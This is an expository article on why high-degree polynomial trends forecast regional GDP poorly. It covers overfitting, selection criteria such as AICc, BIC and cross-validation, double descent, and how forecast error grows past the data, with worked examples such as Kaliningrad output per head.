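# Polynomial trend extrapolation of economic time series: why high-degree fits forecast poorly beyond the observed range

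## Fitting a polynomial to a yearly economic series

A polynomial trend is a curve of the form a + bt + ct² + …, where t is time, fitted to a series of dated figures such as a region's yearly output. Its degree is the highest power of t, so a straight line has degree 1, a quadratic degree 2, and a cubic degree 3. To make a forecast, the analyst extrapolates by calculating the curve's value for years after the last observation. Dudley Cowden published a warning against extrapolating polynomials in 1963, but people still do it, partly because it takes seconds and needs only the series itself. Raising the degree almost always makes the curve fit past figures more closely, and never less closely, but it usually makes the forecast worse.

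### Regional GDP and its short series

Regional GDP, or gross regional product, is the value added in a region in a year, meaning the value of what its firms and public bodies produce minus the goods and services they buy and use up in production. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates it for more than 3,000 counties and, in *GDP by County* (2026), recommends using the figures to compare the size and growth of local economies.

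The series are short. Spain's regional accounts run from 2000 to 2024 for the autonomous communities and to 2023 for the provinces (Eurostat, 2025), which gives 25 and 24 values. US county series are about as long. The first release, in December 2019, covered 2001 to 2018 (California State Association of Counties, *GDP Stats Shed Light on CA County Growth*), and six more years have been added since. Connecticut is an extreme case because BEA has replaced its counties with planning regions, each of which had only one value, for 2024, in the February 2026 release.

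Yearly figures also arrive late and are later revised. Spain publishes a year's figures by the end of the following year, finalizes them up to three years after the year ends, and reviews its sources and methods at least every five years. After a government shutdown, BEA (2025) moved the release of its 2024 county figures from 3 December 2025 to 5 February 2026. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product by County and Personal Income by County, 2024* (2026) also revised the figures for every year from 2020 to 2023. Anyone who had fitted a curve to a county's series therefore had one new point and four revised ones, all at the end of the series, where a forecast begins.

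In their survey *Regional economic forecasting*, Lehmann and Wohlrabe (2014) name missing data, infrequent publication and large revisions as the field's most striking problems. They found only one study of regional revisions, which covered labour-market figures and concluded that regional revisions are larger than national ones. Small economies are also volatile. In 2024, for example, real GDP rose 76.6% in Carter County, Montana, and fell 46.3% in Baca County, Colorado.

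A nominal series measures each year's output at that year's prices. A real series removes price changes, for example by restating every year in 2017 dollars. According to Eurostat, Estonia reports regional GDP both at current prices and at the previous year's prices; dividing this year's output at last year's prices by last year's nominal output gives growth without inflation. Regional price data are scarce, so the real figures are partly approximate. For US counties, BEA applies national price indices industry by industry. The Regional Economic Analysis Project points out that this assumes local producers sell at national prices. BEA has stopped publishing figures for metropolitan areas, and BEA (2026) warns that the totals users build from county data are of lower quality than its official statistics.

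The choice between nominal and real values matters before fitting. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, shows that US petrol prices rose from 1962 to 1981, but most of the rise disappears after adjusting for inflation, except for the jump from 1979 to 1981. Likewise, a curve fitted to nominal GDP extrapolates inflation and output together, though the two may not continue in the same way.

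### Least squares

Analysts nearly always choose the coefficients a, b, c and so on by least squares. For each year they take the gap between the observed value and the curve, square it, and add up the squares. The best curve of a given degree is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

S = Σ (yₜ − a − bt − ct² − …)²

yₜ is the observed value in year t, and the sum runs over the sample window, the years chosen for the fit. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Each coefficient only multiplies a known number, so a computer can find the minimum by solving a set of linear equations, without trial and error. Using the calendar year as t causes a numerical problem, which the econometrician Pollock illustrates in *Trends in Economic Time Series* with yearly data on US meat consumption from 1919 to 1941.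 By 1941, t³ exceeds 7,300 million while the constant term stays at 1, and numbers of such different sizes make the computer's rounding errors worse. Numbering the years from −11 to 11, with zero at the middle of the window, removes much of this problem.

Pollock justifies fitting a polynomial on the grounds that any smooth function in a certain broad class equals an infinite sum of increasing powers, so a few low powers may approximate a trend whose true form is unknown. He adds an analogy from physics, where a body at constant speed traces a straight line against time and a body under constant acceleration traces a quadratic. The mathematical argument is a good reason to use a polynomial within the observed range, but a truncated sum is generally accurate only near the point around which it was built, so the argument gives little support for extending the curve many years past the end of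 the data. The analogy is weaker still, since no known law keeps a regional economy's acceleration constant.

Suppose a region's real GDP over five years is 100, 104, 109, 113 and 121, and let t be the number of years from the middle year, so it runs from −2 to 2. Least squares gives the line 109.4 + 5.1t and the quadratic 108.4 + 5.1t + 0.5t². The last three rows of the table extend both curves and compare them with invented GDP figures for later years.

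| Year | Actual | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.2 | 100.2 |
| 2 | 104 | 104.3 | 103.8 |
| 3 | 109 | 109.4 | 108.4 |
| 4 | 113 | 114.5 | 114.0 |
| 5 | 121 | 119.6 | 120.6 |
| 6 (forecast) | 125 | 124.7 | 128.2 |
| 7 (forecast) | 132 | 129.8 | 136.8 |
| 8 (forecast) | 137 | 134.9 | 146.4 |

Over the five fitted years, the squared gaps between the data and the fit add up to 5.1 for the line and 1.6 for the quadratic. The two curves differ by at most 1.0 in those years, but by 11.5 three years after the last one.

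### Fit and forecast error

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the series that the curve reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the data to the sum of squared deviations of the data from their average. In the example, R² is 0.981 for the line and 0.994 for the quadratic. Adding another power to the polynomial never lowers R², because least squares can set the new term's coefficient to zero.

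Out-of-sample error is the difference between a forecast and an observed value not used in the fit. The forecast origin is the last year used in the fit, here year 5, and the horizon is the number of years ahead. Lehmann and Wohlrabe found that most regional studies use horizons of one to three years, though a few use fifteen or twenty. Forecasters often summarize these errors with the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. For years 6 to 8, the RMSE is 1.8 for the line and 6.4 for the quadratic, so the line forecasts better even though the quadratic has the higher R².

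That reversal proves nothing by itself, since the quadratic would have forecast better if later growth had been faster. In real series, too, an odd year or a sudden shift can make a poor method look accurate when forecasts start from only one origin. The rolling-origin test addresses this by repeating the forecast from successive origins, using only the data available at each. The documentation for a forecasting package in the R Project's archive gives an example with 25 observations, as many as a Spanish region has. On the Spanish dates, the first fit would use 2000 to 2014 and forecast 2015 to 2017, the next would add 2015 and forecast 2016 to 2018, and the eighth and last would forecast 2022 to 2024. Tashman (2000) complained that researchers had not formally analysed such design choices, which made studies of accuracy hard to compare. According to Lehmann and Wohlrabe, almost all regional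 studies neglect publication delays and revisions, so they test methods on cleaner figures than a forecaster would have had at the time.

### Four uses of one curve

An analyst may fit a curve to a yearly series for several purposes. Interpolation estimates a missing value between observed years. Smoothing shows the general movement in noisy data. Detrending subtracts the curve so that the fluctuations around it can be studied. These uses require the curve to behave well only within the observed range, and a cubic or quartic may do so very well. Extrapolation uses the curve outside that range, where no observations constrain it.

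Pollock fits a cubic to his meat series and notes that it misses some features of the data, so one might reasonably try a quartic. The quartic follows the data more closely, but its left-hand branch turns the other way, and its estimates for the years before 1919 differ radically from those of the cubic. In general, he writes, changing the degree by one reverses the direction of one end of the curve or the other. He concludes that the best device for extrapolating a trend is rarely the best one for describing it within the sample.

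In May 2020, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of daily US deaths from Covid-19 with a "cubic fit" that extended into the future and fell almost to zero by the middle of the month. The statistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), printed the equation, a cubic in the day of the year fitted to the logarithm of deaths. With its rounded coefficients, it gives roughly 1,700 deaths a day for 30 April, about 70 for 15 May and none by 1 June. Extended backwards, it gives about 33 million a day for 1 December 2019. Lumley accepted the curve as a way to smooth weekly variation in reporting, and the Council had defended curve fitting as an aid to visualisation. But he rejected its use for dates outside the data, because nothing in the fitting distinguishes forward from backward in time. Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020), published on the day when deaths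 were supposed to reach zero, recalled that daily tolls had been at record highs when the chart appeared.

### Levels and logarithms

Fitting a polynomial to the level of GDP gives a different model from fitting one of the same degree to its logarithm. A straight line in the level adds the same amount every year, so growth slows in percentage terms. In the example it adds 5.1 a year, which is 5.1% of the line's value in year 1 but only 3.9% of its value in year 7. A straight line in the logarithm, called a log-linear trend, grows by the same percentage every year. Fitted to the same five values, it grows 4.8% a year and reaches 137.7 in year 8, compared with 134.9 for the straight line in the level and 146.4 for the quadratic.

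With a quadratic in the logarithm, the growth rate rises or falls by a nearly constant amount each year. Converting back from logarithms always gives a positive GDP, whereas a falling polynomial in the level can give a negative one. A polynomial in logarithms can still extrapolate poorly, as the Covid cubic did, because small differences in a logarithm become large factors in the original quantity.

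### Polynomials in software and teaching

Commercial planning software includes polynomial fitting as a standard option. Infor LN, which companies use to plan production and stock, can fit a polynomial of any degree from 0 to 9 to past demand. The rule in Infor's *Principle of polynomial regression* is to choose the degree with the smallest "variance of the forecast error". The program computes this figure over the same historical periods it used for fitting, so it measures in-sample fit, with a modest allowance for the number of coefficients. If the user turns on automatic updating, the program chooses the degree itself.

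Infor's final forecast is more cautious than the range of degrees suggests, because it extrapolates with a straight line and uses the polynomial for the seasonal pattern. In the worked example in Infor's *Forecast method*, the program extends the line 54 + 2t and adds the polynomial's average deviation from the line at the matching points of earlier seasonal cycles. The forecast for period 9 is 72 − 13 = 59.

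The forecasting menu in SAS, a statistical package, includes linear, quadratic and cubic curves. SAS's *Time Trend Curves* treats an exponential trend as a line fitted to the logarithm of the series. Excel's polynomial trendlines range from degree 2 to 6, as OfficeToolTips' *Polynomial trend equation and forecast* shows, and the "Forward" field described in Microsoft's instructions extends the curve past the last observation. Regional researchers also use polynomial trends, for instance a quadratic trend for Ukrainian regions.

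Courses teach polynomial fitting with GDP data. *Regression with Polynomial Features for Time Series Forecasting*, a set of programming notes, takes nominal US GDP for 316 quarters from 1947 to 2025, fits curves to the first 253 and tests them on the last 63. The straight line has an R² of 0.857 on the first set and −2.367 on the second. A negative R² means the forecasts were less accurate than using the average of the test quarters for every quarter. The quadratic has an R² of 0.997 on the first set and 0.796 on the second. In this example the higher-degree curve clearly forecasts better, with an RMSE of about $2.2 trillion on the test quarters, compared with $8.8 trillion for the line.

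The straight line is a weak baseline, however, because nominal GDP had grown at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades. A line fits such a series so badly that its fitted value for early 1947 is below zero. The notes do not include a log-linear trend, which would be a more natural comparison. The quadratic also forecasts poorly. Its RMSE on the test quarters is more than eight times its in-sample RMSE, and by the end of 2025 its forecast is about 18% too low. Even within the sample, its fitted values fall from about $930 billion in 1947 to $210 billion in 1958, years in which actual GDP grew. Its R² is still 0.997 because the early values are tiny compared with the later ones.

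Other teaching material is more cautious about polynomial trends. In the textbook chapter *Nonlinear regression*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos advise against using quadratic or higher-order trends in forecasting because the results are often very unrealistic. The Excel guide from Dummies explains how to raise the polynomial's order and says that a higher order fits existing data more closely but makes forecasts less predictable.

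Armstrong lists several attractions of extrapolation: it is objective, inexpensive, quick and easy to automate, and in its pure form it uses only past values of the variable being forecast. The last of these matters a lot in a region that publishes little beyond one GDP figure a year. A polynomial also bends wherever the data bend, and it comes with an R² that looks like a grade. Microsoft's *Choosing the best trendline for your data* says that a trendline is most reliable when its R² is at or near 1, and suggests setting the order of a polynomial by counting the hills and valleys in the data. A user who follows both pieces of advice on a bumpy series of 20 values will end up with a high-degree polynomial.

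## Overfitting: why a closer fit can give a worse forecast

Overfitting means fitting a curve so closely to past figures that it follows their noise as well as their pattern. Noise is the part of a year's figure that carries no information about later years, such as a one-off contract, a bad harvest or an estimate that statisticians later revise. Least squares does not separate noise from pattern, because both contribute to the gaps between curve and data that it minimises. A polynomial with more coefficients can follow more of the noise, and extrapolation carries that noise into the forecast.

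### How a rising degree ends in a perfect fit

Adding a power to the polynomial cannot raise S, the sum of squared gaps, or lower R², because least squares can set the new coefficient to zero. In real data R² almost always rises, even when the new power has nothing to do with how the economy grows, because it stays the same only if the best value for the coefficient is exactly zero.

The end point is a perfect fit. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through n observations from n different years. To build it, take for each observed year i the product

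Lᵢ(t) = ∏ (t − tⱼ)/(tᵢ − tⱼ), over all observed years j other than i.

This product has n − 1 factors, so its degree is n − 1. It equals 1 in year i, when every factor is 1, and 0 in every other observed year, when one factor is 0. The sum y₁L₁(t) + y₂L₂(t) + … + yₙLₙ(t) therefore equals the observed value in every year, which makes S zero and R² one. No other polynomial of degree n − 1 or less matches every observation, because the difference between two such polynomials would be zero in n years, and a nonzero polynomial of degree n − 1 or less has at most n − 1 zeros.

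A polynomial of degree 6 can fit any seven values in a time series exactly, so even seven lottery numbers would give an R² of 1.

### Seven years of output in Kaliningrad

*Сравнительная оценка эконометрических моделей по точности прогнозирования* (Карлов and Мнацаканян, 2024) compares forecasting equations and gives gross regional product per head for Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic, from 2010 to 2022. In thousands of roubles, apparently at current prices, the values for 2010 to 2016 are 208.8, 255.2, 279.1, 287.7, 325.1, 359.6 and 425. The fits and forecasts below are new calculations from these published figures. Each polynomial uses only the seven years to 2016.

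| Degree | Sum of squared gaps | R² | Forecast for 2017 | Forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,338 | 0.956 | 435 | 564 |
| 2 | 835 | 0.973 | 464 | 711 |
| 3 | 113 | 0.996 | 530 | 1,544 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.997 | 499 | 594 |
| 5 | 70 | 0.998 | 544 | 3,811 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1,016 | 78,127 |
| Actual | | | 451 | 659.7 |

The line misses the 2017 figure by 16 and the quadratic by 13. Every higher degree misses by at least 48, and the curve that fits the past perfectly misses by 565. By 2021 its forecast is about 118 times the actual value. (The line that Карлов and Мнацаканян report for the same years has a slightly different slope and gives 436 for 2017.)

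Output per head rose by 46 in 2011, then by 24, 9, 37, 35 and 65 in the years to 2016. A straight line cannot follow this slowdown and recovery, but a cubic can bend to match it, so S drops from 835 to 113. But the same bend continues past 2016. The cubic rises by 104 between 2016 and 2017, almost three times the average yearly increase in the sample, while output per head actually rose by 26.

The quartic's forecast for 2021, 594 against an actual 659.7, is closer than the line's only by luck. The quartic is too high by 81, 117 and 121 in 2018, 2019 and 2020. It peaks around 2020 and is falling by 2021, when it happens to pass near a series that is still rising. It forecasts 426 for 2022, against an actual 675, and negative output for 2024. From 2017 to 2022 its RMSE is 132, compared with 73 for the quadratic and 53 for the line.

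### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain this pattern by splitting the expected forecast error into parts. Suppose each year's figure is f(t) plus noise, where f is the lasting pattern and the noise averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent from year to year. (Independence is a generous assumption for GDP.) Imagine rerunning the sample years many times with the same pattern and fresh noise, fitting a curve of the same degree each time and forecasting the same future year. If y is the actual figure for that year and ŷ the forecast, then

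E[(y − ŷ)²] = σ² + (E[ŷ] − f)² + Var(ŷ),

where E stands for the average over all the reruns.

The forecast error is the sum of the future year's noise, the gap between f and the average forecast, and the gap between the average forecast and the one actually made. Squaring this sum gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero because the future noise is unrelated to the past noise that shaped the fit, and because the individual forecasts' deviations from their average cancel out on average. The average squared error is therefore the sum of the averages of the three squares.

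The forecaster cannot reduce the first term, σ². The second is the squared bias, the error that would remain even if the noise averaged out. A line fitted to a pattern that curves upwards has a large bias, which is why the quadratic did better than the line on nominal US GDP in the programming notes described earlier. The third term is the variance, which measures how much the forecast would change if the sample years had contained different noise. Adding a power usually reduces the bias when the true pattern is curved, but it adds variance whether or not it reduces the bias.

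Independent noise in n years of data varies in n separate directions, with the same average strength in each. A polynomial with p coefficients can match the noise in p of those directions, so on average it absorbs a share p/n of the noise. If the degree is already high enough to leave no bias, the expected mean squared gap between curve and data is σ²(1 − p/n), where σ² is the noise variance. If the same years could produce a fresh set of figures, the expected mean squared gap between the curve and those figures would be σ²(1 + p/n). Each extra coefficient therefore lowers the expected error on the observed data by σ²/n and raises the expected error on new figures by the same amount.

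Each coefficient lowers the expected in-sample error and raises the expected error on new data by 4% of the noise variance σ² with 25 yearly values, and by 14% with seven. A line fitted to seven years has an expected in-sample error of 0.71σ² and an expected error on new data of 1.29σ². For a cubic, these errors are 0.43σ² and 1.57σ², and for a polynomial of degree 5 they are 0.14σ² and 1.86σ². At degree 5, noise alone makes the expected error on new data thirteen times the in-sample error. These figures apply only within the observed years. Past the last observation, each high power adds far more error, because the effect of a small error in its coefficient grows with distance.

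### Criteria for choosing a degree

Since R² always prefers the highest degree, statisticians have devised scores that charge for each coefficient. The oldest in common use is adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p).

As p rises, the fraction (n − 1)/(n − p) grows, so adding a power raises adjusted R² only if it reduces S enough to offset that growth. This penalty is small. If the noise is normally distributed, an irrelevant extra term still raises adjusted R² about a third of the time in a long series, and more often in a short one.

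Two other scores start from the logarithm of S. Let q be p + 1, which counts the variance of the noise as one more quantity to estimate. Then

AICc = n ln(S/n) + 2q + 2q(q + 1)/(n − q − 1)

BIC = n ln(S/n) + q ln n

and the model with the lowest score wins. AICc is the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples, which is the last term. BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, write it with the opposite sign and half the size, as the log-likelihood of the best fit minus (q/2) ln n. They derive it as an approximation to the probability of the data under a model, averaged over all the values its coefficients might take. A model with many coefficients spreads its probability over many possible data sets, most of which did not occur, so the average tends to favour simpler models.

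Cross-validation takes a more direct route. In its leave-one-out form, the analyst removes one year, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing year, and repeats this for every year. Least squares allows a shortcut that needs only one fit:

CV = (1/n) Σ [eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)]².

Here eᵢ is the ordinary gap between the data and the curve in year i, and hᵢ is the weight of that year's own value in its fitted value. A year near the end of the sample has a large hᵢ because the curve bends to meet its value, so the formula enlarges that year's gap more.

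Applied to Kaliningrad's seven years, the criteria disagree. The last column of the table is the square root of CV, in thousands of roubles.

| Degree | Adjusted R² | AICc | BIC | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 50.8 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 0.959 | 61.5 | 41.3 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 89.5 | 29.2 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 0.992 | undefined | 28.7 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 0.986 | not valid | 29.7 | 138.0 |
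| 6 | undefined | not valid | −∞ | undefined |

Adjusted R² and cross-validation both select the cubic, whose forecast for 2021 is more than twice the actual value. BIC makes a worse choice, the perfect fit of degree 6, because ln S is minus infinity when S is zero and no finite penalty can offset that. If the perfect fit is excluded, BIC selects the quartic. Its penalty per coefficient is ln n, which for seven observations is 1.95, slightly less than the 2 in the ordinary Akaike criterion, despite BIC's reputation for strictness.

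Only AICc selects the line. Its small-sample correction is 8 for the line, 20 for the quadratic and 60 for the cubic, and it is undefined at degree 4 because its denominator is zero. With 25 observations the correction for a cubic would be only about 3, so AICc would penalize higher degrees much less on a typical regional series than it does here.

*Selecting predictors*, another chapter of the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, recommends AICc, AIC or cross-validation over BIC for forecasting. Given enough data, BIC will find the true model if there is one among the candidates. The chapter argues that there rarely is one, and that even the true model need not forecast best, because its coefficients are only estimates. That is a sound reason for the recommendation, but when the predictor is time, all of these scores are limited because their formulas don't include the forecast horizon.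 A cubic therefore gets the same score whether the analyst wants a forecast for next year or for ten years ahead, though the risk is very different.

### Why leaving out middle years is the wrong test

Cross-validation went wrong in the example because most of its tests measure interpolation rather than forecasting. When the analyst omits 2013, the values for 2012 and 2014 still constrain the curve on either side. The cubic fitted to the remaining six years gives 300 for 2013, against an actual 288. Five of the seven omitted years lie between observed neighbours like this. Omitting 2010 tests extrapolation backwards in time. Only omitting 2016 resembles a forecast, and it tests just one year ahead.

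The degree-5 polynomial's errors are between 13 and 42 for the five inner years and 254 for each of the two end years. An analyst who scored only the inner years would have judged the polynomial mediocre and missed the much larger errors at the ends. Inner years are even easier to predict in economic data, because a boom or slump usually lasts several years, so the years on either side of a missing year tend to share its conditions.

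Holding back only the latest year does test a forecast, but a single test can mislead. Fitted to 2010–2015, the cubic gives 436 for 2016, close to the actual 425, while the line gives 383. An analyst relying on this test would choose the cubic and then miss 2017 by 79. The cubic did well because 2016 happened to have the largest increase in the sample.

A rolling-origin test relies less on any one year, and it can score each horizon separately. In the Kaliningrad sample, moving the origin back by one year reverses the ranking, with the cubic overshooting 2015 by 46 and the line falling short by 9. But if every fit must have at least five observations, seven years of data provide only these two origins. Over both, the RMSE is 30 for the line and 34 for the cubic, which is too close to show which forecasts better. An analyst with so few years of data has to exclude high degrees before the test,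 because the test cannot reliably rule them out.

### The objection from polynomials of enormous degree

Some recent machine learning work on double descent seems to contradict all this. In double descent, the error on new data falls as a model gains coefficients, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes where the number of coefficients equals the number of observations, so that exactly one polynomial passes through every point. Beyond the peak, infinitely many do, and standard routines return the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. This is a form of regularisation, meaning any rule that favours small or simple coefficients.

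The outcome then depends on how the analyst writes the polynomial. Many demonstrations use the Legendre polynomials, which begin 1, t, 1.5t² − 0.5 and 2.5t³ − 1.5t, instead of the plain powers 1, t, t² and t³. Any polynomial can be written either way. Between −1 and 1, the Legendre polynomials of higher degree oscillate more, so keeping their coefficients small keeps the curve from wiggling. Below the peak, there is only one least-squares curve of each degree, so the choice of basis makes no difference. The Kaliningrad forecasts would be the same in the Legendre basis, apart from rounding.

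Polson and Sokolov drew 20 noisy points from a sine wave between −1 and 1 and fitted Legendre polynomials of degree 1 to 50. The error on new data was low at degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond degree 30. They conclude that one can get a good model without searching for the best degree, but their example shows only that degree 50 did better than degree 20. They describe degree 5 as the classical optimum.

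*Free Poly* (2025), a blog post with code, fits polynomials to 50 noisy points from a curve with two nearly vertical stretches. The RMSE against the true curve was 0.212 at degree 5 and about 67 million at degree 49, where the polynomial passes through all 50 points. In the Legendre basis, it fell to 0.216 at degree 10,000, but with plain powers it never came back down. Even in the Legendre basis, a low degree remained the best choice for 50 points. Very high degrees did best with 600 points, but no yearly regional series is that long.

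This kind of overfitting can occur even without noise. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fitted polynomials to 51 exact values of a smooth step-shaped function, evenly spaced from −1 to 1. At degree 50, the largest error exceeded ten million because the curve swung wildly between the points near both ends. This behaviour, known since 1901, is called the Runge phenomenon. At higher degrees, regularisation removed the huge swings, but the fit never became very close. Trefethen concludes that for simple problems in one dimension, the approach "cannot compete with more targeted methods". Fitting a trend to a yearly GDP series is one such problem.

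All three demonstrations use observations from across the interval from −1 to 1, and *Free Poly* and Trefethen measure the error over that interval. They show that a regularised polynomial can behave well between observations, but a GDP forecast depends on how the polynomial behaves after the last observation.

*Free Poly* includes one trial of extrapolation, in which the data cover only −0.5 to 0.5 and the plot extends the degree-10,000 curve to −1 and 1. The curve decays towards zero outside the data, which the post calls graceful, and diverges rapidly beyond −1 and 1. Decay to zero would be a poor forecast for an economy. If the years 2010–2016 filled the middle half of the interval, a curve with the same behaviour would show Kaliningrad's output falling towards zero by 2019, when the actual figure was 517. An analyst could subtract a straight line first, so that the curve decays to the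 line instead, but the forecast would then come from the line.

Wein and Wojtowytsch explain the decay mathematically in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation* (September 2026), which studies what happens as the degree grows without limit while the data stay the same. For the Chebyshev basis, a close relative of the Legendre basis, they prove that the smallest-coefficient curve tends to zero over the interval as a whole, while still passing through every observation in ever narrower spikes. A constant equal to the average of the data usually approximates the true function better. They conjecture that Legendre curves also tend to zero, but much more slowly, which would be consistent with the good results at degree 10,000.

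Their most favourable theorem covers a case that resembles steady growth. If the true function is a sum of powers with no negative coefficients, as an exponential is, and the chosen polynomial, written in plain powers, has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, then polynomials of very high degree stay close to the function. The theorem assumes exact data, and its bounds apply between the first and last points. In one of their illustrations, with 15 points, the high-degree curves are indistinguishable from the true function within the range of the data but change rapidly just outside it, below −1.

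A more modest version of the objection survives. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a modeller should keep a flexible curve and penalise complexity, with a penalty that increases with the power:

loss = misfit + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th power. The curve then uses high powers only where the data strongly call for them. In simulations on three functions, a degree-15 polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than an ordinary quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size. So a high degree is not harmful in itself. The harm comes from leaving the high coefficients free, as trendline tools and ordinary least squares do.

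Even so, Wilson's general guarantees concern average error on cases like those in the sample, and the simplest of them assumes independent observations. Future years lie outside the sample. For small data sets, Wilson claims only that the penalised polynomial is competitive with models that exclude high powers. For a region with 25 yearly figures, then, the most we can expect from this approach is a curve about as good as a low-degree one, and only up to the last observation. *Double Descent* (2024), another paper on double descent in linear models, attributes the second fall in error to added terms that approximate the quantity of interest well. Higher powers of time may do that between 2010 and 2016, but those seven figures are no evidence that they do so in 2021.

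## How errors grow past the last observation

Polynomial forecasts become less accurate the further they extend past the data, even when the analyst has chosen the right degree. If a region's GDP follows a cubic trend plus independent yearly noise, a fitted cubic has no bias, and its expected squared forecast error is the variance of the future year's noise plus the variance of the fitted curve. The curve's variance is small inside the sample window because observations on both sides constrain it. Past the last observation, it rises with every further year, and faster for higher degrees.

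### The variance of a forecast

A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the observed values. For an unbroken run of years, the weights depend only on the number of years, the degree and the horizon. Laderman and Laderman (1982), in *Simplified Forecasting by Polynomial Regression*, could therefore print them in advance, for 2 to 20 observations and degrees 1 to 7, so that a forecaster could skip the fitting and simply multiply and add. If each year's noise is independent with variance σ², the weighted sum has a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Let h be that sum. The future year adds noise of its own, so the variance of the forecast error is

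σ²(1 + h), where h = x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀.

Here x₀ is a column of the powers of the forecast year, 1, t₀, t₀² and so on up to the degree of the polynomial. X is a table with one row of the same powers for each observed year. The prime mark swaps rows and columns, so X′X contains the sums of products of these powers over the sample window. The superscript −1 means the matrix inverse, the matrix counterpart of division. Multiplying (X′X)⁻¹ by σ² gives the variances of the estimated coefficients and shows how their errors move together. Multiplying that result by x₀′ on the left and x₀ on the right gives the variance of the fitted curve's height in year t₀. For an observed year, the same product without σ² is the hᵢ used in leave-one-out cross-validation.

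For a straight line the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where n is the number of observed years and t̄ is the middle of the window. The term 1/n comes from uncertainty about the line's level. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope, which does no harm at t̄ and more harm the further the forecast lies from it.

The standard error of a forecast is the standard deviation of the yearly noise multiplied by the square root of 1 + h, the error multiplier. The multiplier doesn't depend on the GDP figures, so an analyst can calculate it before seeing them.

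Guest (1950) published such figures, as curves and tables for equally spaced observations, in *Estimation of the Error at a Point on a Least-Squares Curve*. Cowden (1963), in *The Perils of Polynomials*, warned forecasters, "It is extremely dangerous to extrapolate a polynomial trend." He compared standard errors across degrees, numbers of observations and positions in time. He was most interested to find that the relative variance of a degree-m trend value (h in the notation used here) is itself a polynomial of degree 2m in the distance from the middle of the window.

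The gap between the fitted curve and the true one is a polynomial of degree m whose coefficients are the errors in the estimated coefficients. The variance is the average of the squared gap, so it is a polynomial of degree 2m. Far from the middle of the window, the standard error therefore grows roughly as the distance to the power m. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the standard error of a line, multiplies that of a cubic by 8 and multiplies that of a degree-6 polynomial by 64.

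Errors start to grow before the data end. With a cubic fitted to 15 years, h is 0.15 in the middle year and 0.67 in the last observed year. It reaches 1.84 one year after the last observation and 35 five years after it. *The Smoothing of Time Series*, a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, made the same point about any curve fitted to a whole series: its probable error "is bound to be large at the ends".

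### Multipliers for 15 and 25 years

For n consecutive years and a forecast one year ahead with a polynomial of degree d, h has a closed form:

h = Σ (2j + 1)(n + j)!(n − j − 1)!/(n!)², summed over j = 0 to d.

The exclamation mark means factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to the given number. Every term is positive, so each added power raises the variance. The table gives the error multipliers for 15 years of data and for 25 years, about the length of a Spanish regional series.

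| Degree | 15 years, 1 ahead | 15 years, 5 ahead | 25 years, 1 ahead | 25 years, 5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 2.32 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 1.37 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 17 | 1.64 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.29 | 52 | 2.04 | 13 |
| 6 | 5.15 | 163 | 2.65 | 31 |

For a region with a GDP of €50 billion and yearly noise of 2%, or €1 billion, the multipliers are standard errors in billions of euros. With 15 years of data, a line has a standard error of €1.14 billion one year ahead and €1.26 billion five years ahead, mostly from the future year's own noise. A cubic's standard error rises from €1.7 billion to €6 billion over the same horizons. If the economy grows by 2% a year, it adds about €5.2 billion in five years, so the cubic's standard error is larger than the growth being forecast. At degree 5, the standard error five years ahead is €52 billion,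 more than the region's GDP.

Adding ten years of data helps a lot at a fixed horizon, but much of the gain comes from lengthening the window relative to the horizon. A cubic fitted to 25 years of data has a multiplier of 6.3 ten years ahead, slightly worse than that of a cubic fitted to 15 years of data five years ahead.

*Prediction intervals*, another chapter of the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, notes that when a method has estimated coefficients, the standard deviation of its forecasts is slightly larger than that of its residuals, and that forecasters often ignore the difference. They are right to do so for simple methods. For a line fitted to 25 years of data, the difference is 8% one year ahead, but for a cubic fitted to 15 years, it is 500% five years ahead.

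A polynomial of the correct degree can even forecast worse than one of a lower degree. Suppose the true trend is a quadratic with coefficient c on t². A line misses the curvature, so its forecasts are biased. A fitted quadratic is unbiased but has more variance than the line. The line's squared bias and the quadratic's additional variance grow in the same proportion with distance, so the line has the smaller expected squared error at every horizon if c is smaller in size than the standard error of the quadratic's estimate of it. For example, with 15 years of GDP data and noise with a standard deviation of €1 billion, trend growth could rise from €0.8 billion a year at the start of the window to €1.2 billion a year at the end, and the line would still forecast better on average.

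### A perfect fit

When a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all n observations, the weights in its forecast of the next value are binomial coefficients with alternating signs. For three observations, the forecast is 3y₃ − 3y₂ + y₁. Laderman and Laderman derive the weights from differences. Subtracting each value of a polynomial from the next lowers its degree by one, so n rounds of subtraction reduce a polynomial of degree n − 1 to zero. Writing out that zero in terms of the original values and solving for the next value gives the forecast.

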